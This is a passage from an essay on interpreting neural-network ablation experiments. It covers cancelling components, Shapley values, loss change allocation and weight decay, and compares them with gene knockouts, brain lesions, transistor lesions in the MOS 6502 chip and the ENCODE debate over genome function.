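Training doubled B's strength because B cancelled part of A's output, so there is some truth in the claim that B is there to lower the loss. But A and B have exactly the same ablation effect, so a researcher can't tell from that effect which of them training strengthened and which it weakened.

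A different replacement would not reduce the rise in loss. Zero is both the average of *a*·*z* and the constant that does the least damage, so the rise of 4 contains no avoidable spoofing. Replacing A's activity with its activity on another input would raise the loss to 8.

The example is artificial, but real networks also contain components that work against each other. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), for instance, describes "writer" and "canceller" heads. Biology has a partial counterpart in toxin–antitoxin pairs (Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo, 2020, *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*). A cell with such a pair makes both a poison and its antidote. It needs the antidote as long as it makes the poison, but it can lose both without harm.

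### Shapley values

One could blame the misleading result on removing components one at a time. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's reward fairly among its members, takes every combination of components into account. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied it to neurons.

The calculation starts with every component removed and restores them one by one in a random order. Each time, one records how much the restored component changes the score. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

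*φᵢ* = average of [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)]

Here *V* is the score and *S* is the set of components restored before *i*. Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because no other way of dividing the score has all the properties they wanted. A component that never changes the score gets 0, and two components that are always interchangeable get equal values. If the score is the sum of two other scores, each component's value is the sum of its values under those two scores.

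The cancelling pair has only two orders. With the loss as the score, A raises it from 0 to 4 if A comes first and lowers it from 4 to 0 if A comes second, so A's average effect is 0. The same is true of B. Ghorbani and Zou mention a pair like this, in which each neuron does harm unless the other is present, as an interaction their formula accounts for.

A Shapley value of 0 is a reasonable measure of how much the pair helps. But a neuron whose weights are all zero also has a Shapley value of 0, so the value does not show that A and B write strong signals. It also distinguishes A from B no better than ablation did.

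Shapley values are more useful for the opposite problem, where components look useless because they can replace each other. Suppose two heads can each match brackets alone, and the loss is 0 with either or both and 1 with neither. Each head has an ablation effect of 0, because the other still matches brackets when it is removed. Yet both may have developed in training because they match brackets, for instance if engineers switched off random parts of the network during training, which makes spares useful. The Shapley value of each head is −½, so each gets credit for half of the reduction in loss.

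The number of combinations doubles with every added component, so for large networks researchers have to estimate Shapley values from random samples. Ghorbani and Zou did this for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. Removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference.

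These results identify the filters the finished network depends on. The calculation uses no information about training, so a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model would have the same Shapley values.

### Credit for change during training

In 2019 researchers at Uber proposed a measure that does use the history. Loss Change Allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced, divides the total change in loss during training among the parameters. At each small step it multiplies a parameter's gradient by the distance the parameter moved, and it adds up the results over the whole of training:

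credit of parameter *i* = ∫ (∂*L*/∂*θᵢ*) d*θᵢ*

A negative total means the parameter's movements lowered the loss. The totals for all the parameters add up to the change in loss. In the cancelling pair, the loss fell by 4. Both weights had the same gradient and moved the same distance, so each gets −2.

For component A, that −2 is credit for shrinking from 3 to 2. It correctly describes the effect of that change, but reading it as credit for A's presence would wrongly suggest that training built A up, when training actually shrank it. A credit of 0 doesn't show that a weight is unimportant either, because a weight that happened to start at a useful value and never moved would have a credit of 0 however much the network relied on it.

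Lan and colleagues applied the method to small networks that classified handwritten digits or small photographs. They found learning surprisingly noisy. In an average step, between 50% and 58% of the parameters that had any effect lowered the loss, and the rest raised it. Most parameters lowered the loss in about half of the steps. Different layers also learned most at the same moments more often than chance would explain.

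In one type of network, the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole of training. When the researchers froze the last layer at its random starting values, the network reached a lower loss than when they trained that layer. They suspected that the layer was reacting too late to changes in the others. Engineers often use momentum, which bases each step on an average of earlier gradients, and with the usual setting those gradients are about nine steps old. When the researchers shortened the delay for the last layer alone, it gradually went from raising the loss to lowering it. Nearby layers then lowered the loss less, and some began to raise it.

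The frozen layer is a real case in which removal would mislead. Everything the network computes must pass through the last layer to reach the output, so the network could not classify anything without it. Removing it must therefore greatly increase the loss, even though training never changed its weights. The other layers had learned to work with its random values.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) later applied the idea to language models. It divided the change in loss separately for each example, and among directions in parameter space that can combine many parameters. The paper tested this on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed only which digit of the answer the model was predicting. The new method also identified the examples in which the model had to carry a digit.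 It can therefore reveal more about what a movement of the weights was good for, but it still attributes changes in loss to movement.

### Parts that others have come to depend on

The network that learned to work with a random last layer depended on something that training had not built. A network can also depend on a part that training did build, even after the part has lost its original use. Saphra describes this possibility in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, using the example of attention heads in models like BERT that link a verb to its subject or object. One research group found that removing these heads did more damage than removing others, which seems to show that the model uses them to process grammar.

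Saphra suggests that the heads may instead be vestigial. Other components, including some that generate noise and some that cancel it, could have adjusted to the heads' output by the time the model had a more complex method that did not rely on them. Removing the heads would upset that balance and raise the loss, even though their grammatical work no longer mattered. The rise would therefore be a poor guide to what the heads were for.

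Biologists have studied how such dependence can arise without any benefit. Linquist and colleagues describe a stretch of genetic material in a bread mould, *Neurospora crassa*, that has to be cut out of an RNA molecule. In some strains it can cut itself out, while in others an unrelated protein happens to stick to it and hold it in shape. Because the protein did this, mutations that would otherwise have stopped the stretch from cutting itself out did no harm, and some spread by chance. These strains now need the protein, and the dependence tends to last because several mutations would have to reverse to end it.

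Biologists call this constructive neutral evolution. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes the outcome as an "accidental dependency" and stresses that the organism is no fitter than before. Deleting the protein would now harm the organism, but that doesn't show that natural selection ever favoured the protein for sticking to the RNA.

Dependence arises differently in the cancelling pair, because B developed to counter harm that A was already doing. Linquist and colleagues think this is less likely in evolution, because the organism would first have to survive a period of reduced fitness. This obstacle doesn't apply to a neural network, which starts with random weights that write noise into the output and can perform badly until training corrects it.

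### Parts that leave no trace

Removal tests can also fail in the opposite way. Removing a part from the finished network may do no harm even though the network could not have developed without it, because the part mattered only as a step towards something else. Saphra compares such parts to webbing that an animal evolves for gliding before it has wings.

A head's importance can change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed heads that help small language models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. In a model with 14 million parameters, removing one head did damage at earlier stages of training, while removing another head in the same layer did damage at later stages. A researcher who tested only the final model would have missed much of what the first head did. The result does not show that the second head needed the first.

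### Whether the present loss keeps a component in place

The best reply is to give up the origin claim and defend the maintenance claim. How A arose may not matter. If A became weaker now, the loss would rise and gradient descent would correct the weakening, so A stays because of its effect on the loss.

Many philosophers of biology would accept an argument of this form. Christie and colleagues quote definitions by Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith that base function on recent selection. Linquist and colleagues use the term "maintenance function" for an effect that selection now protects, whether or not that effect explains how the trait arose. They add that experiments can often confirm a maintenance function, but biologists can only infer an origin function.

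The reply works if B stays fixed. With *b* held at −2, the loss is (*a* − 2)², and any change in *a* produces a gradient that returns it to 2. But B can change too. If something pushes *a* from 2 to 2.1, both weights have a gradient of 0.2, and gradient descent lowers them equally until they reach 2.05 and −2.05. This restores the sum to 0 without returning *a* to 2. If both weights grew or shrank in magnitude by the same amount, the loss would stay at 0 and no gradient would bring them back. Training on this loss therefore keeps only the sum of the weights at 0, which is also their sum when both are 0.

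The difference *a* − *b* stays at 4 because nothing in training pushes it to change. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) showed that if some change to a network's weights leaves the loss the same for every input, then gradient descent with very small steps preserves a matching quantity. For the cancelling pair, the change is to add an amount to *a* and subtract the same amount from *b*, and the preserved quantity is *a* − *b*. Training on random batches also preserves it, because this change leaves the loss on every batch the same. The final strength of A is therefore half the initial difference, which was set at random.

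*Proper Function and Recent Selection* (2022) raises a similar objection to theories that base function on recent selection. A trait may persist because no variants have arisen for selection to remove, in which case its persistence is no evidence that selection is maintaining it. It may also persist because selection favours it for some other effect.

Weight decay supplies the missing force. Suppose training minimises

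(*a* + *b*)² + *λ*(*a*² + *b*²)

where *λ* is the strength of the decay. The difference between the weights now shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = −2*λ*(*a* − *b*), so *a* − *b* = 4 exp(−2*λt*)

Here *t* is the number of steps times the learning rate, for small steps. The pair erodes while the task loss stays close to 0. If *λ* is 0.01, then by *t* = 100 the difference has fallen from 4 to about 0.54, and removing either component raises the loss by only about 0.07. A would have survived if the loss had been keeping it in place.

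Some programs subtract *λ* times each weight, without the factor of 2, and the difference then shrinks as exp(−*λt*). Kunin and colleagues used this version and tested the prediction in the final layer of VGG-16, a large image classifier. In that layer, adding the same number to all the weights leaving a neuron does not change the classifier's predictions. The sums of these weights shrank along the predicted curves, and did so faster with stronger decay.

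There is a similar test in nature. The prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with individual markings, which help it spot the eggs that cuckoo finches leave in its nest. In her essay on the prinia, Saphra reports that birds with such markings lose them over many generations after spreading to islands without these parasites. This is good evidence that the parasites had been maintaining the markings. The corresponding evidence in a network is that a component fades once its effect stops lowering the loss.

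Erosion may be too slow to help much, though. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used for one network, the difference would take about 69,000 steps to halve, so a short training run could end with the pair almost intact. The networks that Lan and colleagues studied had no weight decay, so the difference would not fade at all.

### When the inference holds

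The maintenance claim is well supported when a component's effect on the loss does not depend on the other components. Suppose the loss is (*a* − 2)² plus terms that do not involve *a*. Training brings *a* to 2 from any starting value, and removing the component by setting *a* to 0 raises the loss by 4. With a weight decay of 0.01, *a* settles at about 1.98, and the present loss keeps it there because the gradient of the loss balances the decay.

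The origin claim requires more, because *a* could have started at 3. Training would then have weakened the component, just as it weakened A, and its credit under Loss Change Allocation would be −1. If *a* started at 0, its credit would be −4, the ablation effect with the sign reversed. In general, when a component starts with no effect and contributes to the loss independently of the rest of the network, removing it raises the loss by as much as building it during training lowered the loss.

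Few components of a language model are likely to be that independent. Nam, Conklin and Yang (2025) found in *Causal Head Gating* that the roles of individual heads in Llama 3 models depend on their interactions with other heads. But a weaker condition is enough for the origin claim. The component must start with a negligible effect, and strengthening it must lower the loss throughout its formation. Gradient descent then builds the component because strengthening it lowers the loss, even if the size of the benefit depends on what the other components do.

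Researchers can test this condition if they have checkpoints, and it distinguishes A from B. At every point in training, strengthening A would have raised the loss, while strengthening B would have lowered it. For the bracket head, they would also need to measure the loss on closing brackets separately, since a head that grew because it helped with quotation marks would otherwise pass the same test.

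## What gene knockouts and lesions show in biology

Biologists were removing parts to see what goes wrong long before anyone ablated an attention head. Geneticists remove genes from cells and animals, and neuroscientists study brains with a lesion, which is damage to one region from an injury or an operation. Their work shows several ways the effect of removing a part can differ from the part's purpose.

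### How a knockout works

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein, and a knockout disables it completely. In *Decoupling gene functions from knockout effects by evolutionary analyses*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a standard procedure for yeast, replacing the whole target gene with URA3, a gene that lets yeast make uracil. Yeast needs uracil to grow, so only cells with the new gene survived on food without it. The researchers confirmed each replacement with a DNA test and examined several independently made copies of each knockout, in case one had picked up an unrelated mutation.

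Biologists then compare the knockout with the normal organism. If mice without a certain gene are deaf, they say that the gene functions in hearing. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Transcriptomic and proteomic effects of gene deletion are not evolutionarily conserved*, call this the gold standard for inferring what a gene does. They also point out that textbooks define a gene's function as its selected effect. Biologists who rely on knockouts therefore infer a selected effect from a current one. A researcher who ablates the bracket head and concludes that training built it for brackets makes the same inference.

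Most gene knockouts do far less damage than one that causes deafness. Only about 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory, according to El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, and many mouse and zebrafish mutants look normal. One reason is that organisms face few challenges in a laboratory. *Beyond Mendel*, a review of the relation between genes and traits, notes that biologists usually find more functions when they test knockouts under more natural conditions.

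### Genes that back each other up

A knockout can also look harmless because another gene does the same job. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues measured how much biologists miss for this reason when they remove one gene at a time (*Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, 2008). They used a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes because testing every combination of genes in living yeast would be impossible.

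The model contains the chemical reactions in a yeast cell and the genes that each reaction depends on. It looks for the reaction rates that give the fastest growth, on the condition that the cell uses up every intermediate substance as fast as it makes it:

maximise *c*·*v*, subject to *Sv* = 0

Here *v* is the list of reaction rates, each within set limits. *S* is the table of how much of each substance every reaction makes or consumes, and *c* specifies the product of interest, in this case the mixture of ingredients a growing cell needs. A knockout shuts down the reactions that can't run without the gene.

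Removing one gene at a time revealed 131 genes that affect growth, 101 of them essential. The researchers then estimated each gene's Shapley value by removing genes one after another in many random orders. By this measure, 215 genes made a statistically significant contribution. The researchers report that single knockouts miss at least 33% of the contributing genes, though comparing 131 with 215 gives 39%.

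The missed genes contribute little to growth, though. The essential genes alone account for about 95% of the total. A redundant gene gets a small Shapley value because removing it affects growth only if its backup is already gone. Growth also requires all of the cell's ingredients, so any gene that is indispensable for even one ingredient is indispensable for growth, and these genes receive most of the total Shapley value.

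Single knockouts did much worse when the researchers asked which genes help to make each of 41 ingredients, including 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Single knockouts linked 148 genes to at least one ingredient, while multiple knockouts linked 341. For some ingredients, single knockouts found only 20% of the contributing genes, and those genes accounted for only 40% of the total contribution. How misleading it is to remove one part at a time therefore depends on which capacity of the system one measures.

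These results come from a model that assumes a damaged cell always finds the best reaction rates still available, so it underestimates how often knockouts are lethal. It predicted lethal single knockouts 13% less often than laboratory experiments found them, and lethal pairs 28% less often. But the experiments confirm that backups are common. Deutscher and colleagues cite one in which biologists tested about 600,000 pairs of yeast genes and found some 4,000 pairs that the cell cannot lose together. Those pairs involved about 1,000 genes, almost all of which the cell could lose singly. Nautilus' *Why Some Genetic Miscues Are Helpful* (2016) reports that the geneticists Charles Boone and Brenda Andrews went on to test every possible pair, using 23 million strains of yeast.

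A harmless knockout is therefore weak evidence that a gene has no function. If two genes were perfect substitutes under all conditions, losing either would do no harm, so selection could not stop mutations from eventually destroying one of them. A backup gene that has lasted for a very long time probably also does something else, or does the shared job under conditions the experiment didn't test.

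### Organisms that adjust to the loss

A backup gene can already be active before a knockout. In genetic compensation, the activity of other genes instead changes after the knockout and makes up for the loss. For example, mice that lack the gene Rpl22 still make proteins normally. The protein from Rpl22 usually suppresses a closely related gene, so when Rpl22 is missing, the related gene becomes more active and takes over.

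Biologists have often noticed compensation because two ways of disabling a gene gave different results. One of these, a knockdown, leaves the gene in place but reduces its working product, for instance with a molecule that blocks the gene's messages. In zebrafish, a knockdown of the gene *egfl7* causes severe blood vessel defects, yet most fish with a mutated *egfl7* look healthy. El-Brolosy and Stainier report that researchers traced at least part of the difference to the Emilins, a group of proteins that the mutants made in larger amounts but the knockdown fish did not.

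To test whether the blocking molecule was toxic, the researchers injected it into fish that already had the mutation. A toxic molecule would have harmed these fish too, but they developed minor defects or none. Sztal, McKaige and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage*, got a similar result with a zebrafish muscle gene. Their mutants had only mild muscle defects, which the injection did not make worse, and a related gene had become more active.

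Organisms sometimes seem to respond to the damaged gene itself rather than to the missing protein. Mouse cells without a working gene for β-actin, a protein that helps give cells their shape, make more of the related γ-actin. When researchers restored the β-actin, the extra γ-actin remained.

Compensation doesn't explain every healthy mutant. *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?* points out that some mutations leave a gene partly working, so the supposed knockout is incomplete. Compensation can also vary between mutants. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a later review of zebrafish research, reports a case in which older mutants compensated but younger ones did not.

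When researchers ablate a component of a trained neural network, the other components receive different input and may respond in a way that preserves some of the behaviour, which researchers call self-repair. This is only a partial counterpart to the compensation that can follow a gene knockout, because ablation does not change the network's weights.

### Effects that only the damage creates

Redundancy and compensation hide a gene's functions, but a knockout can also produce effects unrelated to what the gene normally does. Li and Zhang explain this with two proteins, A and B. When A binds to B, B sets off a useful process and cannot bind to a third protein, C. Deleting the gene for A stops the useful process but frees B to bind to C, which may start a second process that never occurs in a healthy cell. If selection favoured A only for starting the useful process, then preventing the second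 is a by-product, although a biologist judging by the knockout alone would count both as functions of A.

Removing a gene can have side effects that make the gene seem to have extra functions, which biologists call spurious. *The nonessentiality of essential genes in yeast provides therapeutic insights* (2016) shows that even death can be such a side effect. Yeast cells die without the gene ADE13, which carries the instructions for an enzyme that helps make purines. Cells need purines for their DNA, but a lack of them does not explain the deaths, because yeast on rich food can live without making its own purines and survives the loss of any other gene in the same pathway.

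The researchers suspected that the missing enzyme caused a poisonous substance to build up. If so, blocking production at an earlier step should save the cells, and it did. The enzyme normally processes two substances. Cells without ADE13 survived when the researchers also deleted the gene needed to make one of them, SAICAR, but the researchers found no survivors when they deleted the gene needed to make the other, so SAICAR was the likely poison.

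This was not the only such gene. The researchers took 280 strains of yeast, each with one essential gene they could switch off, and searched about 60 million cells of each strain for survivors with a helpful second mutation. They found five essential genes that the cell can survive losing if it also loses another gene. As with the cancelling pair of network components, removing one part does great harm on its own but little or none if the other part is removed too.

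### Evolutionary conservation as a test

In 2016 one member of Liu's group proposed comparing related species to tell real functions from spurious ones. Related species should share real functions because selection preserves them, while spurious effects should vary between species because they depend on accidental details of the cell.

Liu and colleagues tested this on HAP4, a yeast gene whose protein switches other genes on. When they deleted it, the activity of 195 other genes changed. Of these, 65 belonged to a few related processes, consistent with HAP4's known role in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. The other 130 were scattered across unrelated processes. The changes were about equally large in both groups, so the size of a change did not indicate whether it was part of HAP4's normal function.

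They then deleted HAP4 in a related species that had separated from the first about ten million years ago. There, 18 of the 65 clustered effects (28%) appeared again, but only 7 of the 130 scattered ones (5%) did. They also crossed two strains of yeast to get 24 offspring with different mixtures of genes. Half of the offspring lacked HAP4. Among them all, HAP4 had a significant effect on 17 of the 65 clustered genes and on only 1 of the 130 scattered ones.

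Most of HAP4's clustered effects did not reappear in the other species either, but HAP4 could have been a special case. Li and Zhang compared far more genes in two yeasts that separated about 500 million years ago. Much of their cellular machinery still does the same work. For example, 83% of the genes they share are either essential in both species or essential in neither. If knockout effects reflect function, deleting a shared gene should change the activity of many of the same genes in both species.

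The effects of the same gene in the two species overlapped barely more than those of unrelated genes. The median overlap for 41 shared genes was 11.1%, compared with 10.8% when the researchers paired each gene with an unrelated one from the other species. They also compared protein levels after 2,242 deletions and found no more overlap for the same gene than for unrelated ones. Sorting the effects into related processes, which had worked for HAP4, made no difference.

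Poor measurement can't explain the result. When two laboratories deleted the same gene in the same strain, the effects had a median overlap of 53.5%, compared with 5.9% for different genes. The effects of a deletion depended on the cell's other genes. Li and Zhang looked at data from deleting the gene HIS3 in strains that differed from one another by at most three genes. The effects in any two strains typically overlapped by about a quarter, no more than the effects of deleting two different genes in one strain.

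This is strong evidence that most changes in gene activity after a knockout do not reflect what the gene is for. It is weaker evidence about effects on the whole organism, such as deafness, because Li and Zhang had no comparable data on those and think by-products may be less common there. Effects on the whole organism can also depend on its other genes. Mice without the gene for a growth-factor receptor die around implantation in one strain, in mid-pregnancy in another and three weeks after birth in a third, according to *Rapid Intraspecies Evolution of Fitness Effects of Yeast Genes*.

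Conservation has limits as a test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an effect may be useful in only one species, in which case the test would give a false negative. It can also give false positives, because a by-product that always accompanies a useful effect will be just as widespread. Heart sounds, for example, occur in every mammal.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In all these cases, biologists had to infer what a part was for and couldn't look up the answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that people had designed, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's early games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and produced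 a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three "behaviours". They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

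Some transistors were necessary for only one game. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor" by the reasoning that biologists apply to deaf mice. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The chip was designed years before Donkey Kong came out, and no transistor is specific to a game. The transistors form simple circuits that any program may use, such as adders, which add two numbers.

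An adder also shows how a general part can seem specialised. It adds binary numbers column by column and carries a 1 when a column overflows. Suppose that only one of the three games, while starting up, adds numbers big enough to carry into the last column. A fault in the transistor that handles this carry would stop only that game. The transistor's function would still be to carry, and it would be linked to that game only because the other two didn't need that carry during startup.

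The finding that 1,565 transistors seemed unnecessary may also be misleading. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the test covered only the start of three programs. Other programs, or later stages of the same ones, might need some of these transistors.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. A transistor that mattered only for that sum would be easier to interpret. Neuroscientists can rarely do the same, because even a simple task for an animal involves seeing, attending and moving. Interpretability researchers can come closer by writing thousands of test sentences that differ only in whether a bracket is open. But a language model does many things at once to predict the next token, so a "bracket head" may be a general part that the test sentences happen to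 need, like the adder's carry.

### Double dissociation

A single lesion can make a brain region look more specialised than it is. Suppose a patient with damage to one region fails task 1 but can still do task 2. The region may do something that only task 1 requires, but task 1 may also be harder. If both tasks draw on one general resource, and task 1 needs 80% of it while task 2 needs 50%, any injury that leaves 60% will produce this pattern.

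A double dissociation adds a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who fails task 2 but can still do task 1. One shared resource cannot account for both patients, because an injury that leaves too little for task 2 (less than 50%) also leaves too little for task 1.

In a famous example from the study of memory, surgeons in 1953 removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could still repeat a short string of digits, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. Another patient, K.F., could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet his long-term learning was close to normal. Neither ability can simply be an easier version of the other, so the two must depend on at least partly different processes.

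The same design would strengthen a claim about the bracket head. If removing it harms the model's handling of brackets but not quotation marks, brackets may just be easier to disrupt. Finding a second head whose removal harms quotation marks but not brackets would make that explanation much less likely.

A double dissociation still doesn't identify what either part does. If disabling one transistor in the microprocessor stopped only Donkey Kong, and disabling another stopped only Space Invaders, this double dissociation would correctly show that the two games rely on partly different transistors. But neither transistor would be for a game, and the results wouldn't show which sums the transistors help to compute.

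### How much of the human genome is functional

Biologists argued publicly over the two senses of function after a large project called ENCODE (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) published its catalogue of the human genome in 2012. Most human DNA doesn't code for proteins, and for decades many biologists had thought most of it was junk. ENCODE's researchers announced that 80.4% of the genome was functional.

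Researchers on the ENCODE project counted DNA as functional if it showed certain biochemical activities, such as being copied into RNA or bound by proteins. They chose these activities because genes and switches with well-established functions show them. *On causal roles and selected effects* calls this bad logic because DNA can share a property with functional DNA without being functional itself. Cells are noisy, and some proteins will bind to DNA where this achieves nothing.

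Liu and colleagues imagine a protein that recognises the seven-letter sequence ATCGATC. DNA has four letters, so if the letters were random, the sequence would appear once in 4⁷ = 16,384 places. The human genome is about three billion letters long, so it would contain some 180,000 copies by chance. The protein may bind at many of them, and ENCODE's original standard would count every one it binds as functional. Knocking out the protein would be a similarly flawed test of function, because it could change the activity of any gene that happens to lie next to a chance copy.

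Critics such as Dan Graur and Ford Doolittle replied in 2013 that function requires selection. By that standard, the functional share of the genome is much lower. Liu and colleagues estimated that only 10% of the genome appears to be under selection. In *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) proposed that biologists say every part of the genome has effects but only some parts have functions. Doolittle thought the mistake came from a deeper habit, and complained in an interview, *The Philosophical Approach*, that many molecular biologists believe every letter of the genome is there for a reason, as if natural selection had taken over from a God who makes no junk.

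Most of the gap between 80% and 10% comes from the choice of definition, so more data of the same kind would not have closed it. The higher figure does not measure causal-role function either, because a protein can stick to DNA without contributing to anything the cell does. ENCODE's evidence was closer to the correlation claim about the bracket head than to the current-effect claim. According to Liu and colleagues, the consortium eventually dropped its original definition.

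### What biologists learn from knockouts

Biologists still use knockouts, which are good evidence of what an organism depends on now, in a particular strain and environment. They are also useful in combination. If a cell survives losing either of two genes but not both, the genes probably support the same process by different routes. And if deleting one gene cancels the harm from deleting another, as with ADE13, biologists can often work out which step comes first and what goes wrong in between.

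Proteins often work together in groups, and deleting any member of a group should disturb the same processes. Liu and colleagues tested this in 54 known groups of yeast proteins. They sorted each deletion's effects into clustered and scattered ones, as they had for HAP4. In 24 of the groups, the members shared significantly more of their clustered effects than of their scattered ones, and no group showed the reverse. Biologists can therefore use shared effects to find genes that work together, even when many individual effects are accidents.

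This works even when the visible effects in two species seem unrelated. Some human genes associated with breast cancer have counterparts in a small worm, where mutations in them produce unusually many male offspring. This does not mean that the genes are for preventing males. *Model Organisms Facilitate Rare Disease Diagnosis and Therapeutic Research* explains that both effects result from faults in how cells respond to DNA damage, so the worms can help researchers find other human genes involved in the same response.

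Knockouts can also suggest treatments without settling why a gene evolved. Some people inherit a faulty version of the human counterpart of ADE13, which can cause seizures and intellectual disability. Doctors had tried various treatments, but none had been proven to work. Treatments for such diseases usually aim to restore the missing function, but the yeast results suggested blocking an earlier step instead, so that the harmful substance never builds up. In worms, knocking down the counterpart of ADE13 stunted growth, but the worms grew almost normally when the researchers also knocked down the gene for the earlier step.

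## Ablation experiments on trained networks

Ablating part of a network avoids several problems that biologists have with knockouts. The network was trained with the part in place, its weights stay the same, and the researcher can put the part back and run exactly the same text again. Ablation also takes little compute. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn, with all the necessary controls, in under four minutes on a computer without a graphics chip.

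To find out whether a head affects the output, one has to change what the head does, because looking at its attention pattern is a poor substitute. Early researchers assumed that a model relies on the words its heads attend to most. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace how that assumption failed. Researchers found that they could change attention patterns drastically without changing the model's prediction, and that removing the words with the most attention often made little difference. Some heads with high attention weights were dispensable, while others that looked minor were essential.

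### What to put in a component's place

Suppose the bracket head's activity is a single number, 4 when a bracket is open and 2 when none is, and a bracket is open in half the texts. We define the damage as the squared difference between the number later layers receive and the number they would receive in the intact network.

| Method | What replaces the activity | Average damage | Question it answers |
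|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 10 | What happens if the head writes nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | Its average, 3 | 1 | What happens if later layers always receive a typical value? |
| Resample ablation | Its activity on a random text | 2 | What happens if later layers receive a normal value from an unrelated text? |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its activity on a matched text that differs only in the bracket | 4 | How much does the output depend on this one difference? |
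| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage, here 3 | 1 | How well could the rest of the network do without the head's information? |

The first two methods and the last all replace the head's output with a constant, so they remove the same information about the text. Zero ablation does 10 units of damage, while the other two do 1 unit each. The extra 9 units occur because later layers never normally receive a 0 from this head.

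Li and Janson give a general argument for this. If a replacement doesn't depend on the text, its damage is the average of the damage done by each constant it might use, so it can't do less damage than the best constant. Any damage beyond the best constant's must be spoofing, the harm done by false information. In the table, spoofing accounts for half of the damage from resample ablation.

In a real network, the best constant can differ from the mean because later layers do not respond in proportion to their inputs. Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. In GPT-2 small, the best constant for the median component did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage from even these gentler methods therefore came from abnormal activity downstream.

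They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, using texts in which random names replaced the original ones. These texts are neutral, whereas the matched texts in the table carry the opposite signal. Optimal ablation ranked the components in nearly the same order as counterfactual ablation (a rank correlation of 0.907), while zero ablation's ranking was much less similar (0.590). Counterfactual ablation needs a suitable partner for every text, which is hard to construct for most of what a language model does. Optimal ablation needs no partners, but it may not remove all spoofing, because every possible value of a component may carry some information to later layers.

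### Removing the right thing

An ablation can also remove the wrong quantity. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, each producing 64 numbers. The layer puts these 768 numbers side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, so each output number mixes all the heads. To remove one head, a program has to zero that head's 64 numbers before the multiplication. Huang found an existing program that zeroed 64 of the output numbers instead.

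Zeroing a value before the projection can have a different effect from zeroing one after it. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the projection turns these into *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₁ − *h*₂. Zeroing *h*₁ before the projection changes the outputs to *h*₂ and −*h*₂, which removes the first head's contribution entirely. Zeroing the first output instead leaves 0 and *h*₁ − *h*₂, which removes only part of each head's contribution.

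Huang tested both versions on a copying task. The model read four random words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty and correct versions correlated at only 0.057. The five most important heads under one version were all different from the top five under the other.

The choice of score can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of simple sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, although it typically gave the right word a probability of only about 44%. Removing a head could lower that probability to 30% without changing accuracy, as long as the right word remained the most probable. Huang therefore used the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, measured in nats.

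Some heads rank highest partly by luck, so measuring their effects on the same examples used to choose them would exaggerate those effects. Huang therefore chose the top five heads on half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of these heads raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces the probability of the right word by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the 2,000 sets had an average effect as large as that of the chosen five.

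These heads clearly affect copying, but they may affect everything else as well. To test this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on sums from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the five heads, and 77 of 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large (*p* = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The difference fell to 0.056 nats, and *p* rose to 0.274. Four of the five heads are in the first two of the model's twelve layers, where damage can affect all later layers, so general disruption is a plausible explanation.

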